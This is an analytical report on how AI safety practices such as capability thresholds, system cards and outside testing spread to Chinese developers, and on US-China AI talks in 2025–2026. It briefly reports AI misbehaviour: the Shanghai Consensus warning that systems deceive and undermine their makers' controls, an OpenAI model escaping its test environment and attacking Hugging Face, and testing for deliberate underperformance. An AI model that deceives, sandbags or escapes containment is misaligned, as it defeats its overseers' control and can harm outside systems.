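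The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a smaller forum, have brought together leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada since 2023. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the 2025 World AI Conference, describes the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai that July. In a joint statement, the Shanghai Consensus, participants warned that advanced systems might deceive people and escape their control. They asked developers for assurances of safety and called for global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. In earlier statements, participants had treated these dangers as mostly in the future, but in this one they wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls.

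The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Concordia AI names only two with ties to commercial developers: Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun. A year later xAI had one of the lowest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, and StepFun has no known safety framework. A signature from an adviser or founder evidently commits the company to very little.

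The World AI Conference reaches more of the industry. In 2025 it gave AI safety and governance a main session for the first time, though the number of forums on the subject rose only from 15 to 16. At that session Yu Xiaohui, the head of the state think tank CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT tests models and drafted the industry's safety commitments, so Yu is better placed than most speakers to turn a warning into a test. But the revised commitments released at the session don't mention these weapons. None of the five companies that had newly joined the commitments was a leading model developer. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE.

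*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues) describes two American visitors' different impressions of the conference. Paul Triolo, who concentrated on safety institutions, saw a major change in thinking. A leading safety researcher joked to participants that Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin heard that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Both may be right if the exchanges had influenced researchers and officials more than companies.

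Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. This is plausible for large evaluations, but a company doesn't need advanced chips to write a safety framework.

Concordia AI is the main go-between for Western researchers and Chinese institutions. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus, and in 2025 Concordia co-hosted a closed workshop on AI crises with groups from Tsinghua, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework, sits on the working group that drafts China's AI safety standards, and tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Concordia can therefore bring a method that Western researchers publish to both a Chinese standards committee and a Chinese developer.

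Much of what English readers know about Chinese AI safety, including several of the events above, also comes from Concordia AI, which benefits if this work seems to matter. But Concordia has been critical too, calling the safety practices that Chinese companies disclosed in July 2025 "relatively generic".

In the best-documented case of advice from abroad, METR and SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its safety framework. No Chinese company is known to have had similar help.

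### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025 with an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s. Invitations to foreign events, such as the Bletchley summit, helped make their concern respectable in China. Scientific exchange worked here much as the theory predicts, although it produced an institution rather than a change in any company's testing.

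The association is a coalition of existing bodies. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry, is a more surprising member because it has little record in AI. It may be there to represent economic development. The association's best-known figures are Andrew Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

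The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. It does not test models itself, although several members do. Its Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The English name puts "safety" before "development", which suits an organisation that mostly addresses foreigners.

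In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to Elmgren and colleagues. A Chinese official publicly confirmed that July that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues think the government supports it largely because it wants to take part in global discussions. Contact with Americans is also harder because Washington put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List in March 2025. The listing restricts technology transfer and still allows conversation, but American researchers who are unsure what counts as technology transfer may well stay away.

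The association also lacks power over developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably its most capable tester, but Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so those companies would have a commercial reason to refuse.

Singer and colleagues regard the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. That seems right about ideas, but companies have to adopt the practices, and the association has no authority over them.

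### How thresholds reached a Chinese test

The idea of a capability threshold has spread far and changed as it spread. Some steps in that process are documented, while others are inferred from timing and resemblance.

| Date | Step | Link to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a policy with capability thresholds | Documented: Anthropic credits ARC Evals, now METR, for the approach |
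| May 2024 | The Seoul signatories, including Zhipu, promise to set thresholds | Partly documented: Britain had collected companies' policies before it co-hosted the summit |
| July 2024 | Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes yellow and red lines | Inferred from the timing and the similar idea |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" | Inferred, though Zhou is one of its leaders |
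| July 2025 | Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI publish a framework with yellow and red lines, and the laboratory reports tests of 18 models | Documented: the framework follows Zhou's proposal, and the tests use British software |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI publishes its tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Documented that Concordia AI worked on both; inferred that the earlier framework shaped the tests |

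The strongest link between Western and Chinese practice is Inspect, a program that Britain's AI Security Institute built for running evaluations. Elmgren and colleagues report that Shanghai AI Laboratory used it. A tester can write a task and its scoring rule once, then run them on many models. Anyone can download Inspect for free, so the laboratory could adopt some of Britain's methods without an agreement or a meeting.

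The link to Zhou's first proposal is weaker. He presented his red lines two months after the Seoul summit as part of his "45-degree law", the principle that safety should improve in proportion to capability, following the diagonal on a chart of the two. Anthropic had promised in May 2024 to publish a list of "Red Line Capabilities", but Chinese officials had used "red lines" in other fields for years, so the shared phrase is weak evidence of borrowing. Zhou may have got the idea from Western policies or from colleagues in China, or thought of it himself.

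Thresholds also weakened as they spread to DeepSeek, which has adopted testing but, as far as outsiders can tell, no duty to stop. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if a model reached a threshold without adequate protection. The Shanghai framework still has a zone in which a developer should suspend work. DeepSeek paid for an outside test after releasing its model, but has published no rule about what it would do if the result were bad.

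Public benchmarks may spread the practices faster than any of these institutions. In July 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. About five weeks later Z.ai published scores on the same test for both that model and its successor. Z.ai may have been responding to CAISI, or it may have wanted to compare its models with American ones on a familiar test. In either case, foreign testers had helped establish what a developer would be expected to report.

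### Copying, or the same danger?

The best evidence that Chinese developers copied American ones is the names they chose, such as Tencent's "System Card" and ByteDance's "preparedness" unit. Z.ai's limited release of GLM-5.3 to security partners is weaker evidence. It came a few months after Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, but software companies have long warned defenders about a flaw before telling everyone, and Z.ai's security partners would have known that custom without Anthropic's example.

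The timing of these changes is harder to explain by copying alone. ByteDance took nearly three years to follow OpenAI in using the word "preparedness", and Tencent could have written a system card for an earlier model. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking in 2026, which may help explain the timing.

Developers may also learn as much from a leading rival's accidents as from its good practices. That summer, Triolo recounts, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident was public, so a Chinese safety team could use it to argue for more testing without having read OpenAI's policies.

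Moonshot looks like the clearest case of an independent response. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use their models that were best at hacking. A company that intends to publish its weights can't do that, so Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data instead.

Dangerous abilities alone don't explain restraint either. DeepSeek is not known to have held back V4.1 Flash, although the model outscored the filtered Kimi on Moonshot's hacking test.

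Most likely, the danger determined roughly when Chinese companies acted, while American examples supplied some of the forms their response took. An engineer who suddenly has to report on a risky model will probably look at how OpenAI did it before inventing a new kind of document.

Chinese companies may now be copying each other as well. Z.ai delayed its weights in August, Moonshot announced its filtering in October, and Tencent's card and DeepSeek's assessment followed in November. These companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and Tencent's security laboratory had helped to test GLM-5.3. If domestic rivalry is now spreading the practices, American examples had to reach only one or two Chinese companies to influence the rest. Tencent would be the more likely source if Alibaba later published its first system card with the same headings and tests as Tencent's, rather than those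 of OpenAI's latest.

### When the leaders retreat

Emulation has a weakness because leading developers can weaken or drop the practices that others copy. The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

A pledge that applies only if rivals do the same gives those rivals no example to follow. Still, there is a reasonable argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one, and the world may end up no safer. METR's original proposal made some allowance for this risk.

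Chinese developers have so far adopted the practices that leading American developers kept: system cards, safety units, outside tests and limited releases. None is known to have published a rule that would require it to halt development. American developers' weakening of their own commitments can't be the original reason, because the Chinese industry's commitments already lacked such a rule in December 2024, when Western promises were stronger. But it does make the omission easier to defend, because opponents of a halting rule at Chinese companies can now point out that Anthropic has loosened its own.

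Naver removed its promise to withhold risky systems in July 2026, after leading companies had begun to weaken theirs. It gave other reasons, and nothing shows that the American companies influenced it. G42, by contrast, apparently hasn't revised its framework since February 2025, and the framework still requires it to pause work on a model's capabilities if it can't secure the weights. A developer that copies an early framework and doesn't update it can end up with stricter written rules than the companies it copied.

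Safety commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour can also weaken one another. SaferAI has criticised OpenAI for letting some of its decisions depend on the risks that other companies accept. Moonshot aims only to avoid pushing open models past the most capable closed ones already available. If Moonshot released a model just below that limit with weak safeguards, OpenAI could cite it as a reason to relax its own requirements and release a stronger model, which would raise Moonshot's limit. Both companies could keep their commitments throughout, yet no level of danger would require either to stop.

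### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments could agree on a limit that applied to developers in both countries. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the dialogue ended with the change of American administration, mainly because the diplomats and White House staff involved had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

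Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement. In July, former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Gaining that insight is a good reason for a government to attend, but it wouldn't by itself make any model safer.

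The two presidents met again in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) still uses "AI".

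On 10 November, just before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This was the most promising item for developers. If the exchange took place, a Chinese tester might learn which tasks reveal a dangerous hacking ability, or how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

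The reported results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November were much narrower. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no exchange of testing methods or measures for developers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety but gives no details of what the guardrails would require.

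No developer is known to have changed its practices because of the talks. Tencent published its system card the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but it had promised the card on 4 November. DeepSeek's assessment appeared about a week after the meeting, too soon for the meeting to have prompted the work. The companies may have expected the summit to bring more attention to Chinese AI and wanted to look responsible, though that is a guess.

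Even a real exchange of methods would affect a release only if a Chinese institution adopted the tests, got access to the model early enough, and had its findings taken seriously by someone able to delay the launch. Asia Society describes the problem as a gap between expertise and authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory knows how to test models but apparently can't demand access to them, and CAISI's arrangements with American companies are voluntary. Secrecy is another obstacle. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the government's benchmark for advanced cyber abilities is classified, so officials could hardly share it with China.

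The incident channel might reach developers sooner, since a government can report only the incidents it knows about. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. If both governments agreed that a model's escape from a test environment counted as serious, they would have a reason to require developers to report escapes, even those that harmed nobody. Graylin suggests a shared vocabulary for incidents and cites as a precedent the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding accidents at sea. Those navies also distrusted each other, but they agreed on what their ships should do when they came too close.
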